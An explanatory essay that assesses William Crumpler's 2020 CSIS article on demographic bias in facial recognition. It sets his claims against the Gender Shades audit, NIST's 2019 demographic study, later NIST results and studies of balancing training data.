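# William Crumpler on demographic bias in facial recognition algorithms

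## What tests had shown about bias in facial recognition by 2019

William Crumpler was a research assistant at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, when its technology blog published his short article *The Problem of Bias in Facial Recognition* in 2020. The article discusses findings by several research groups that facial recognition software makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Crumpler drew most of his evidence from a test published in December 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and argued that better software would slowly remove the differences.

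### How the software compares faces

Facial recognition software compares two images of faces and scores how likely they are to show the same person. The developer trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, on a large number of photographs labeled with who is in them. The trained network converts a face, usually one that was not in the training photographs, into a vector, a list of numbers that contains information about identity.

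*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the NIST report that Crumpler relied on, describes how the program compares two vectors and produces a similarity score. A score at or above a threshold the operator has set beforehand counts as a match, and anything lower counts as a non-match.

This can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a match between images of two different people: a stranger looks into someone's phone and it unlocks. A false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person: the owner looks into the phone and it stays locked. To measure both, a tester collects N scores from pairs of images that show the same person and M scores from pairs that show different people. At a threshold T,

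false negative rate = (same-person scores below T) ÷ N

false positive rate = (different-person scores at or above T) ÷ M

Raising T lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Most systems use a single threshold for everybody, so error rates can differ between groups. In a hypothetical example, an operator picks a threshold at which 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different men from one country produces a match. If the network gives women from another country vectors that lie closer together, the same threshold may produce a match in 1 in 200 comparisons between different women from that country. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies miss this because they report false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. That amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which hides the difference an operator would see.

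Facial recognition takes two forms. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches for one face in a database of enrolled faces, which specialists call a gallery or, in policing, a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for general readers, gives the example of an office building that admits its employees by camera, where the right answer is either the name of one employee or "none of the above".

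The consequences of an error depend on how facial recognition is used. When it unlocks a phone, a false negative means the owner has to try again, while a false positive gives someone else access. When an agency searches travellers' faces against a list of people it has deported, a false negative lets someone on the list through, and a false positive leads officers to stop a legitimate visitor.

Investigative searches are a special case. The operator applies no threshold, and the program returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to review. Every search therefore produces candidates, even if the person sought is not in the gallery. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate are immaterial in this setting. The human reviewer's accuracy matters instead, and it also varies a good deal from person to person.

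### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made bias in face software a public issue. It tested face classification, in which software assigns a single image to a category, here male or female, and did not test verification or identification. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Buolamwini's interest began with a coding project. The project's face-tracking software worked on lighter-skinned colleagues but did not consistently detect her face until she put on a white mask, she told the House science committee (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, June 2019).

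The existing test sets were poorly suited to checking whether this was a general problem. In IJB-A, a benchmark NIST released in 2015, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, the countries' populations have skin colours towards opposite ends of the human range, and the portraits were public and mostly well posed.

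Gender Shades labelled the portraits by skin type rather than race because people within one racial category can look very different and the categories vary between countries. A dermatologist assigned the final labels using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. The male and female labels were based on names, titles and appearance.

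In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each classifier misclassified the following shares of faces.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
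| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company might have advertised the overall figures in the bottom row, but they hide large differences between groups. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set and between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors, depending on the classifier. A breakdown by skin type alone or by sex alone would not have shown this. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, yet it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

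The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so photo quality could have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African portraits, which had comparable resolution, consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women ranging from 23.8% to 36.0%, and Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on anyone else. This is a good check, but it rests on small numbers, since only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women. It also doesn't establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that skin colour might not be fully responsible, and that it might be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

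Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the test in August 2018. They found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse, with Amazon misclassifying 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50%. Buolamwini and Raji were asking whether public naming makes companies fix their products. The contrast suggests that it does, although Amazon and Kairos had not been measured earlier, so it is unknown how much they had improved on their own. The improvements do show that gaps as large as those seen in 2017 were not a fixed limit of the technology. The new versions still did worst on women of colour, but the gaps were smaller.

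### Does a test of classification say anything about recognition?

Amazon disputed the result. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud-computing unit, replied that the researchers had tested "facial analysis" and that facial recognition is a different technique, according to Inquirer Technology's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. Within days, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized the press on the same point, writing in its *Note to Press* (2019) that the two technologies are as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

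In December 2019 Grother and colleagues explained the objection in technical terms. They wrote that journalists and others had widely cited the two MIT studies as proof that facial recognition is biased, although neither study had tested a recognition algorithm. A classifier sorts a single image into built-in categories, while a recognition algorithm has no categories and compares two images using different methods. A single recognition error can therefore involve two people, and the age, sex and race of both affect the outcome. A program could be bad at telling whether a face is male or female and still be good at telling two women apart.

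Buolamwini and Gebru measured gender classification and did not claim to have measured anything else. The term is in the subtitle of their 2018 paper, and in the conclusion they call for the same kind of analysis of detection, identification and verification. Grother and colleagues called the studies a "cautionary tale", because membership of a demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces and because the quality of that software varies greatly between developers.

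The researchers made their defence before the NIST report came out, so they were responding to Amazon and the press, not to NIST. In May 2019, Buolamwini told the House oversight committee that recognition is one of a family of facial analysis tasks, all of which need oversight. She pointed out that error rates in the 2018 audit had reached 47% for women with skin types associated with blackness, on a task where a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Matching a face against thousands or millions of others, she said, involves "much larger odds". Her argument shows that identification is hard, but not that it is harder for the same groups of people, which is the point in dispute.

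Buolamwini's reply to Amazon, in a post on Medium, made a stronger argument. She wrote that if a company has sold one biased face product, its customers have reason to doubt the others, and the company should check them all. More than 70 researchers supported her in an open letter in the spring of 2019, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a Turing Award winner. They wrote that bias in one system is "cause for concern in the other", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* gives their reason, which is that the two technologies are related directly or indirectly, depending on how a company builds them. For example, both kinds of software usually have to find the face in the picture first, and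 Buolamwini and colleagues note in their primer that some face detectors perform poorly on darker skin.

The classification results were a reason to test recognition but could not replace the test. Grother and colleagues review the direct evidence on recognition that already existed, most of it from small studies. NIST had known since 2003 that accuracy varies with age and sex. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology ran four algorithms on mugshots and found false positive rates about ten times higher for African Americans than for white people, but lower false negative rates. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas found a similar tenfold gap in false positives between Asian and white volunteers. A Department of Homeland Security study of 525 volunteers found lower similarity scores between images of the same person for those who identified as Black. This would mean more false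 negatives, which conflicts with the Florida result. Each of these studies used only a few algorithms, some of them old or inaccurate, and all tested only verification.

### The NIST study of December 2019

NIST runs a standing programme to which developers submit recognition algorithms for testing. For the demographic study, Grother and colleagues took 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which NIST's news release called a majority of the industry, and ran them on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The algorithms were mostly commercial, but they were prototypes and not necessarily finished products. The images came from databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, in four collections:

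- mugshots taken in the United States
- portraits of people applying for immigration benefits
- photographs from visa applications
- photographs of travellers entering the country at border crossings

The border photographs were of lower quality because officers take them quickly, in whatever conditions exist at the crossing. The other three collections largely meet formal standards for portraits. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, Grother and colleagues used country of birth and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

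How such a test pairs strangers greatly affects the result. Testers had traditionally paired people at random, so a program might have to distinguish an old man born in Poland from a young woman born in Kenya, which is easy. A real impostor is more likely to use the passport of someone similar. Grother and colleagues also measured false positives between people of the same sex, age group and country, and found that the rates rose as the pairs became more alike. On the application portraits alone, each verification algorithm compared about 442,000 images with a similar number of images of other people, producing 195 billion scores.

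Most of the algorithms showed demographic differentials, NIST's term for differences in error rates between groups. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm. Which group had the highest rate depended on the photographs.

| Collection | Highest false positive rates | Highest false negative rates |
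|---|---|---|
| Application portraits | People born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia (lowest: Eastern Europe) | Errors too rare to compare groups well |
| US mugshots | American Indians, with raised rates for African Americans and Asians | Asians and American Indians (lowest: African Americans) |
| Border crossings | Not tested | People born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |

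In the visa photographs used to compare age groups, and in the other collections, false positives were most common among the oldest adults and the youngest children and least common among middle-aged people. Women's false positive rates were two to five times as high as men's across most algorithms and collections, but the differences by race were larger.

The two rows that include African Americans and Africans look contradictory on false negatives, and Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality. Mugshot photographers use a set-up designed to photograph both dark and light skin well, while border officers do not. The researchers also warn that the low false negative rate for African Americans in the mugshots may reflect a shorter time between each person's two photographs rather than race. Another possible explanation is that an algorithm gives higher similarity scores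 to all pairs of faces from one group. More pairs of strangers and more genuine pairs would then clear the threshold, as both NIST and the Florida team found.

Many algorithms had high false positive rates on East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low rates that were sometimes lower than their rates on white faces. Researchers had noticed in 2011 that an algorithm's performance on different races varies with where it was developed, presumably because developers train on the faces available to them. Patrick Grother, the lead author, called the result "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data, and Crumpler later relied heavily on this result.

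The study was the first to measure demographic effects in identification, and for those tests it used only mugshots, a set of 1.6 million from the FBI. False positives were more common for African American women. This finding has the most serious implications, because a false positive in this kind of search can put an innocent person under suspicion. But Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups in identification algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC. NEC's was on many measures the most accurate they had tested.

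Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami, so a factor of 100 describes some algorithms and not the typical product. The factor also gives only the ratio between two groups' error rates. If a threshold falsely matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers in one group, a hundredfold increase brings the rate in another group to 3 in 1,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many comparisons the system makes and what follows from a match.

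The researchers listed several things their study did not cover. They did not train algorithms or invite developers to retrain theirs, so they did not directly test whether different training data would shrink the gaps. They also did not try to explain the results. In particular, they did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone might itself be biased. They did not study the contribution of cameras or the performance of human reviewers either.

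Finally, they used no images from the internet or from surveillance video. This hardly matters for a phone or a passport gate, but it matters more for police work, where a search may begin with a frame from a security camera. Also, tests on border photographs had already shown that the groups with the most false negatives can change when image quality is worse.

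## Crumpler's 2020 article and its reading of the NIST study

Crumpler published his article in the spring of 2020, a few months after the NIST report. The article is about a thousand words long and includes no tests of his own, so its value depends on how well he interpreted other people's tests.

Crumpler first sets out the evidence that accuracy differs between groups, most of it from NIST. He then draws two encouraging conclusions from the NIST report. The first is that differences between groups will shrink as the technology improves, because they were far lower in the algorithms that were more accurate overall. The second is that developers can eliminate bias, because some algorithms showed none. He names the choice of training data as the most important factor and proposes that governments require audits of it. Near the end he turns to watchlists and points out that even an unbiased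 algorithm will affect Black men more if police search mugshot databases in which they are overrepresented. He concludes that the main risks will increasingly come from facial recognition that works as intended.

Crumpler accurately summarizes the NIST results, including the sizes of the differences in false positives and false negatives and the groups involved. He also correctly notes that Gender Shades tested classification, not recognition. His figures for that study are slightly off, but this doesn't affect his argument. He gives an error rate of 1% for "white men", but Gender Shades sorted people by skin type, and no classifier misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

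Crumpler says little about false negatives, because misidentifying someone usually does more harm than failing to recognize them. That is reasonable for police surveillance, but Grother and colleagues write that only the false negative rate matters at a door where impostors almost never try to get in. Crumpler also doesn't mention that the groups with the most false negatives changed with the quality of the photographs. This omission makes bias look more like a fixed property of an algorithm than it is.

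### Do more accurate algorithms have smaller differences?

Crumpler writes that NIST found differences between demographic groups to be "far lower" in more accurate algorithms. Grother and colleagues mostly present this as an expectation, reasoning that more accurate algorithms make fewer errors and so should show smaller differences between groups.

The NIST study does report that more accurate algorithms have smaller gaps between groups in false negatives, though this is partly a matter of arithmetic. If an algorithm fails on 10% of genuine pairs, one group's rate can easily be several percentage points above another's. If it fails on 0.5%, there is little room for a gap. On the border photographs, false negative rates ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10%, and the most accurate algorithms stayed below 1% for almost every group. The absolute difference therefore shrinks, but the relative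 difference may not. Among the more accurate algorithms, rates still varied between countries by a factor of two or three, and people born in El Salvador almost always had a lower rate than people born in Somalia.

The large demographic differences are in false positives, and an algorithm's accuracy is a poor guide to them. Testers usually rank algorithms by counting false negatives at a fixed overall false positive rate, so the ranking doesn't show which groups the false positives affect. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that developers who enter NIST's tests have a main incentive to reduce false negatives overall. That gives them little reason to even out false positives across groups.

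Two algorithms from the report illustrate this. Grother and colleagues describe Imperial-002, from Imperial College London, as one of the more accurate algorithms and Yitu-003, from the Chinese company Yitu, as one of the most accurate. For each, they chose the threshold that gave 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons on US mugshots. They then compared application portraits of men aged 35 to 50 with portraits of other men in that age group from the same country. The table converts the logarithms in their charts into rounded numbers of false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

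| Country of birth | Imperial-002 | Yitu-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 4 | 3 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |
| China | 100 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 250 |

Yitu-003, an accurate algorithm, partly supports Crumpler because its rates are much more even. Grother and colleagues call this an important result because it proves that high rates on East Asian and West African faces are not inevitable. But accuracy does not guarantee even rates. Imperial-002 is also accurate, but it confuses Vietnamese men with each other about 40 times as often as Ukrainian men, and even Yitu-003 confuses Somali men about 80 times as often as Ukrainian men.

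### Did some algorithms have no bias?

Crumpler's most optimistic claim is that some algorithms showed "no discernible bias whatsoever", and that the right algorithms and development processes can therefore eliminate bias entirely. This rests on a much narrower finding, that Grother and colleagues could detect no difference between groups in the false positives of identification algorithms from six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks). The finding does not cover verification or false negatives. In the same trials, false negatives were usually more common among women than men.

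The trials also covered a limited range of people. They used three galleries of mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One gallery contained white men and women, another Black men and women, and the third Black and white men. A separate comparison of similarity scores added Asian men and women. None of these experiments included American Indians, the group with the highest false positive rates when verification algorithms compared mugshots.

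Identification algorithms can behave differently because they have a whole gallery to work with. Searching a gallery of N people gives an algorithm N chances to match a stranger. Grother and colleagues express this as

FMR = FPIR ÷ N

FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return a match. FMR, the false match rate, is the false positive rate of a single comparison. Suppose the gallery holds 1 million people and the operator will accept a false match in 1 of 100 searches for people outside it. The formula gives 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, so only 1 comparison in 100 million may produce a false match. Verification systems typically have a target FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so a large identification system needs a far stricter threshold.

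The formula alone gives no reason to expect less bias. Suppose the false match rate within one group is ten times as high at this threshold, or 1 in 10 million. If everyone in the gallery belongs to that group, about 1 in 10 searches for a group member who isn't in the gallery will return a false match, which is also about ten times the original rate. Many of the identification algorithms showed a similar difference, with about ten times as many false positives for Black women.

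The six exceptions had roughly the same false positive rate whatever the size of the gallery. If they compared the searched face with each gallery face separately, using a fixed threshold, enlarging the gallery from 1.6 million people to 12 million would have multiplied their false positives by 7.5. The stable rate suggests that they adjust their scores to the gallery, a resource that Grother and colleagues say verification systems lack.

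They do not explain the mechanism, but a simple version would measure how far the best candidate's score is above those of the runners-up. If an algorithm gives all the faces in one group high scores against each other, the runners-up will also score high, and a stranger at the top of the list will no longer stand out. A phone or a passport gate compares only two images, so it has no runners-up to use.

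The result still matters for watchlist searches. Grother and colleagues mention a sports ground where a system searched about 21,000 spectators against a watchlist of about 50 people. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, each spectator who is not on the list has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, or roughly ten false alarms per game. For spectators from a group with ten times that false match rate, the chance is 1 in 200. Algorithms without such a difference would spare them many of these false alarms.

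But this is a long way from eliminating bias entirely. Grother and colleagues write that making false match rates the same for everyone will prove impossible, since "there will always be some distribution around a mean". Their goal is rates that are much more even than those they measured.

### How much depends on training data?

Crumpler writes that the selection of training data "appears to be" the most important factor in reducing bias. He explains that an algorithm trained on very few examples of a group will be worse at recognizing members of that group, and cites the Chinese algorithms that did better on Asian faces. Grother and colleagues did not know what data most of the algorithms were trained on. They used the developer's location as a stand-in for that data, and concluded that training data, "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development", can reduce particular differences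 in false positives.

Their results for individual developers only partly fit the theory. Several Chinese companies, including Yitu, Megvii and Dahua, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Deepglint and Sensetime, also Chinese, had raised rates across East Asia, as most foreign developers did. Grother and colleagues conclude that developing an algorithm in China is not enough to ensure low false positive rates on East Asian faces. They also looked for a similar advantage on South Asian faces in the few algorithms they believed came from India and Bangladesh, and did not find one.

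Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Their representation in the data could explain the company's low rates on Chinese faces, but not its fairly low rates on West African faces. Perhaps the number of photographs or the design of the network also matters. Yitu may also have used other photographs, since nobody outside the company knew whether the billion were its entire collection.

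Grother and colleagues also suggest that developers without diverse data might change their cost function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts during training. They cite a 2018 talk by Idemia both for this idea and for how Idemia removed the detectable differences in false positives from its identification algorithm. So Idemia's algorithm, one of the best examples supporting Crumpler's claim that bias can be eliminated, may owe its result more to the training method than to the choice of photographs.

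Photography is a competing explanation for false negatives. Grother and colleagues inspected the border photographs and found that dark-skinned travellers were often underexposed against a bright background. They recommend research into cameras that detect the face and set the exposure for it. More varied training data might help an algorithm handle underexposed photographs, but better photography would address the underexposure itself.

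Crumpler's emphasis on training data rested on a sensible hypothesis, which Grother and colleagues recommended that developers investigate. But NIST had not compared changes to training data with other possible remedies, so the report gave him no basis for ranking them first.

### How others read the NIST report

McLaughlin and Castro shared Crumpler's optimism. In *The Critics Were Wrong*, a January 2020 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, they argued that the best algorithms have "vanishingly small differences" in error rates between groups. They described these algorithms as neither racist nor sexist, and accused several news outlets and activists of drawing misleading conclusions from the many weaker algorithms in the test.

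News coverage had stressed that false positives were up to a hundred times as common in some groups as in others, which is correct for some comparisons. Grother and colleagues often found rates among East Africans about a hundred times those among Eastern Europeans. They compare this to protecting an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one. For one cluster of algorithms, the rates for white men and West African women differed more than a hundredfold, but sex accounted for a factor of almost four.

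Differences between groups within the United States were smaller. On mugshots, Imperial-002 produced 68 times as many false positives for American Indian women as for white men, 47 times as many for American Indian men, and around ten times as many for Black and Asian women. The hundredfold figure does not describe African Americans.

ITIF's description and the press's can both be true of the same algorithm, because ITIF's fits the absolute difference between false match rates and the press's fits their ratio. Imperial-002 falsely matched about 0.15% of pairs of Vietnamese men and 0.004% of pairs of Ukrainian men. The gap is less than a fifth of a percentage point, but a million comparisons in each group would produce about 1,500 false matches among the Vietnamese men and 40 among the Ukrainian men.

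The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, took the optimistic reading further than the evidence allows. It quoted NIST as finding that error rates in verification are "absolutely low" and that demographic differences, where they exist, are "much smaller" than in the gender classification studies. Both phrases come from a passage in the NIST report about false negatives, but the association used them to describe error rates in general. This leaves out the false positives, which Grother and colleagues called their main result.

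Crumpler was more careful than this. He reported that most algorithms showed demographic differences and gave the sizes for both kinds of error. His mistake was instead to turn a finding about a few identification algorithms into a forecast for the whole technology.

### The companion article and the 2021 reports

In April 2020 Crumpler also wrote about accuracy in general, in CSIS's *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems*. He reported that the error rate of the best identification algorithm had fallen from 4.1% in 2014 to 0.08%. This is the share of searches for people in the gallery in which the right person was not ranked first, with no threshold applied. It is a miss rate and does not measure false positives. As in his article on bias, he predicted that the risks will increasingly come from the technology's successes rather than its failures.

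But the companion article also contains the best reasons to qualify that forecast. One leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% on good mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people who might be partly hidden or not facing the camera. In a 2017 NIST test on video from a sports venue, the best algorithm identified 87% of people at one camera position, and the median algorithm 40%. If differences between groups shrink as accuracy rises, as Crumpler argued, they should grow when accuracy falls. His figures therefore suggest that progress on portraits may not carry over to surveillance cameras, or from the best developer to the average one. He did not draw this conclusion in the article on bias.

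He returned to the subject in 2021 with James Andrew Lewis, who directed the technology programme at CSIS where Crumpler had become a research associate. In CSIS's *Questions about Facial Recognition*, they write that the evidence suggests the problem "will disappear as the technology improves". Much of the passage repeats the 2020 article almost word for word, including the claim about algorithms with no discernible bias. They now call training data "one of" the most important factors, which is an improvement.

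Lewis and Crumpler also cite a Department of Homeland Security test of 11 commercial systems, which found that the amount of light a person's skin reflects predicted differences in accuracy better than self-reported race did. They infer that better cameras and image capture could help eliminate bias. The most accurate systems in the test showed almost no demographic effect, which they take as further support for their forecast. It gives some support, but only for false negatives and not false positives, because the test measured how well the systems recognized the same person in two images.

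Their next report, CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, is more cautious. They write that the problem "can be addressed" if developers and operators give enough attention to training and image quality. This is a better summary of NIST's findings because it makes the outcome depend on what people do, not on the passage of time. The Department of Homeland Security, which had an interest in the subject because it uses facial recognition at the border, helped fund both reports, although CSIS states that the conclusions are the authors' own.

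## Whether better algorithms and training data have removed the differences since 2020

Crumpler's first forecast was that differences between groups would shrink as facial recognition became more accurate. Accuracy has improved. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, tracks the results of NIST's continuing tests. On good frontal portraits, the best verification systems missed a third as many genuine pairs in 2025 as in 2020. The most accurate missed 0.13% of them, at a threshold that allows about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons. By March 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed 1 genuine pair in 500 at a far stricter threshold of 1 false match in a million comparisons.

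Misses in identification fell by a factor of five over the same five years. The best system searched 1.6 million mugshots and missed about 1 in 2,000 of the people who were in the gallery, while about 1 in 300 searches for people outside it returned a false match. Systems still miss far more people when the photographs are worse. When the leading mugshot system searched visa photographs for faces captured at a kiosk, its miss rate was about 18 times as high, at roughly 1 in 30.

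### Gaps between groups in the most accurate systems

On its web page *FRTE Demographics*, NIST now publishes a table of demographic results for the verification algorithms that developers submit. NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. As in 2019, NIST measures false positives between people from the same group. It uses good portraits and a threshold that allows 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

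The Federation of American Scientists analysed the table as it stood in March 2025. The top system's false positive rate was about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65 and 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference before rounding. An operator who trusted the nominal rate of 1 in 33,000 would underestimate the rate for the older West African women by a factor of more than 600.

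That figure compares two groups at opposite ends of the range, but the gaps that contribute to it are common. Across the ten best systems, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. Women's rate was about 4.6 times men's, and the rate for people over 65 was about 2.9 times that for people aged 20 to 35. Multiplying these averages gives about 307, so one would expect a ratio roughly in the hundreds for people affected by all three gaps.

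The newer figures also don't look like a clear improvement on 2019, when Yitu-003 confused Nigerian men with each other about four times as often as it did Ukrainian men. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but Crumpler's forecast would not lead one to expect a ratio of 23 among the ten best systems.

The Federation of American Scientists gives several reasons for caution. Narrow groups such as West African women over 65 contain fewer people, so their rates are noisy, and the ratio of two noisy rates is noisier still. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries. Some photographs are also labelled with the wrong name. If two visa files under different names show the same woman, a correct match between them counts as a false positive, and these labelling errors may be more common in some countries than in others. However, mislabelling seems unlikely to explain a false positive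 rate of 1 in 50, because about 2% of the pairs of supposed strangers would have to show the same person.

The report cites Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading facial recognition company, who said that in practice his company finds differences between racial groups of a factor of about 1.5. The report gives no data behind this estimate, and Klare's company has an interest in a low number. But his figure and NIST's may not measure the same thing, because NIST compares people from different parts of the world. In NIST's 2019 study, the differences between groups within the United States were much smaller than those between regions.

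### Absolute and relative differences

Whether Crumpler's forecast came true also depends on whether one measures the absolute or the relative difference in error rates. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of men's faces and 4% of women's, and a better version makes errors on 1% and 2%. The absolute difference has halved from 2 percentage points to 1, but the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

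For some purposes, only the absolute difference matters. If a phone lock fails once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, the factor of two doesn't matter. But more accurate systems are also used more. If the better version in the example handles three times as many women's faces as the old one, it makes 50% more errors on women, even though its error rate is lower.

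The Federation of American Scientists writes that absolute differences are undoubtedly shrinking as systems improve. This is true of false negatives, but not necessarily of false positives. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so a better algorithm misses fewer genuine pairs but its overall false positive rate is unchanged. The absolute gap in false positives shrinks only if the developer evens out the rates across demographic groups or the operator uses the extra accuracy to raise the threshold.

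Raising the match threshold can greatly reduce false matches. If an operator moved from 1 false match in 33,000 to 1 in a million, and every group's rate fell by the same factor of 30, the rate for older West African women would drop from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,500. The ratio between their rate and that of Eastern European men would not change.

The ratio may still matter when errors on portraits are rare. Nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with known identities and demographic labels, so testers cannot easily measure the gaps on poor photographs. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a high ratio on good photographs may predict one at least as high on bad photographs, where errors are common enough for the ratio to affect many people. It cites some evidence that differences grow as the task gets harder, but presents this as a possibility.

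### Some companies reduced the gaps and others did not

NIST has tested successive versions of many companies' software under the same conditions, so it is possible to see whether the ratios fall over time. The Federation of American Scientists took the 20 best verification systems, which came from 12 companies, and examined the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculated how time correlated with three ratios: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35.

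Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios. SenseTime's ratios increased, and the other companies had mixed results. A correlation shows how steadily a ratio changed, not by how much, so a steady fall from 20 to 18 would look as good as one from 20 to 2.

Even so, the pattern is evidence against the idea that making algorithms more accurate also makes them fairer, because SenseTime's software was among the best in the test and its ratios still rose. The pattern fits better with Crumpler's other claim, that developers can reduce bias if they choose the right methods. Klare said that NIST's demographic results had helped his company find differences between racial groups and take steps to reduce them.

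### Does balanced training data give balanced results?

Crumpler thought the selection of training data was the most important of those methods. NIST now gives a cautious version of the same explanation, that an algorithm's similarity scores for one group can differ from those for others because the training data contain too few people from that group.

In an extreme case, a developer might train a network on photographs that include only one Black person. The network could learn to identify that person by dark skin alone, without learning the features that distinguish one Black person from another. It would then give high similarity scores to photographs of two different Black people. The Federation of American Scientists uses this example and, like Crumpler, attributes the better performance of algorithms developed in East Asia on East Asian faces to training data. It also credits more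 balanced data for Microsoft's rapid improvement after Gender Shades, although that system classified faces by gender rather than identifying people.

None of this tests the theory directly. A direct test requires training the same network on different mixtures of faces, as a group at the University of Notre Dame did for men and women. One widely used network was trained on a collection in which only about 27% of the faces were female, an obvious possible cause of its lower accuracy on women. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), the researchers reduced two large collections so that each had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of images of each, then trained a new network on each one.

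They then looked at how well the scores for genuine pairs separated from the scores for strangers. The usual measure of this is d-prime:

d′ = (mean genuine score − mean stranger score) ÷ √((variance of genuine scores + variance of stranger scores) ÷ 2)

A high d-prime means that a threshold can separate genuine pairs from stranger pairs with few errors. On one set of test photographs, balancing narrowed the difference in d-prime between men and women. But with both balanced collections, women's genuine and stranger scores were still closer together than men's.

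In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) varied the ratio of men to women in the training data. They ran 42 trainings, one for each combination of two training collections, three loss functions and seven ratios, and tested the results on three sets of photographs. Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training data contained more images of men than of women. The mixture that minimized the gap did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average, so a developer who tried only to minimize the gap could end up with software that works less well for women.

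In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam and colleagues studied racial bias using BUPT, a training collection that sorts faces into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They defined bias as the variance of accuracy across the four groups, which is zero when accuracy is equal. Giving African faces a slightly larger share than the other groups reduced this variance compared with an equal split, without changing average accuracy. They also found that adding photographs of people already in the collection could raise accuracy more than adding photographs of new people.

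Gwilliam and colleagues made their results more even by changing the mixture of faces in the training data, which supports Crumpler's view that the mixture matters. But these experiments contradict the simpler idea that equal numbers of faces from each group give equal error rates. Equal numbers may not mean equivalent data, either. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Asian and Indian faces in BUPT consistently appear larger in the frame than the others.

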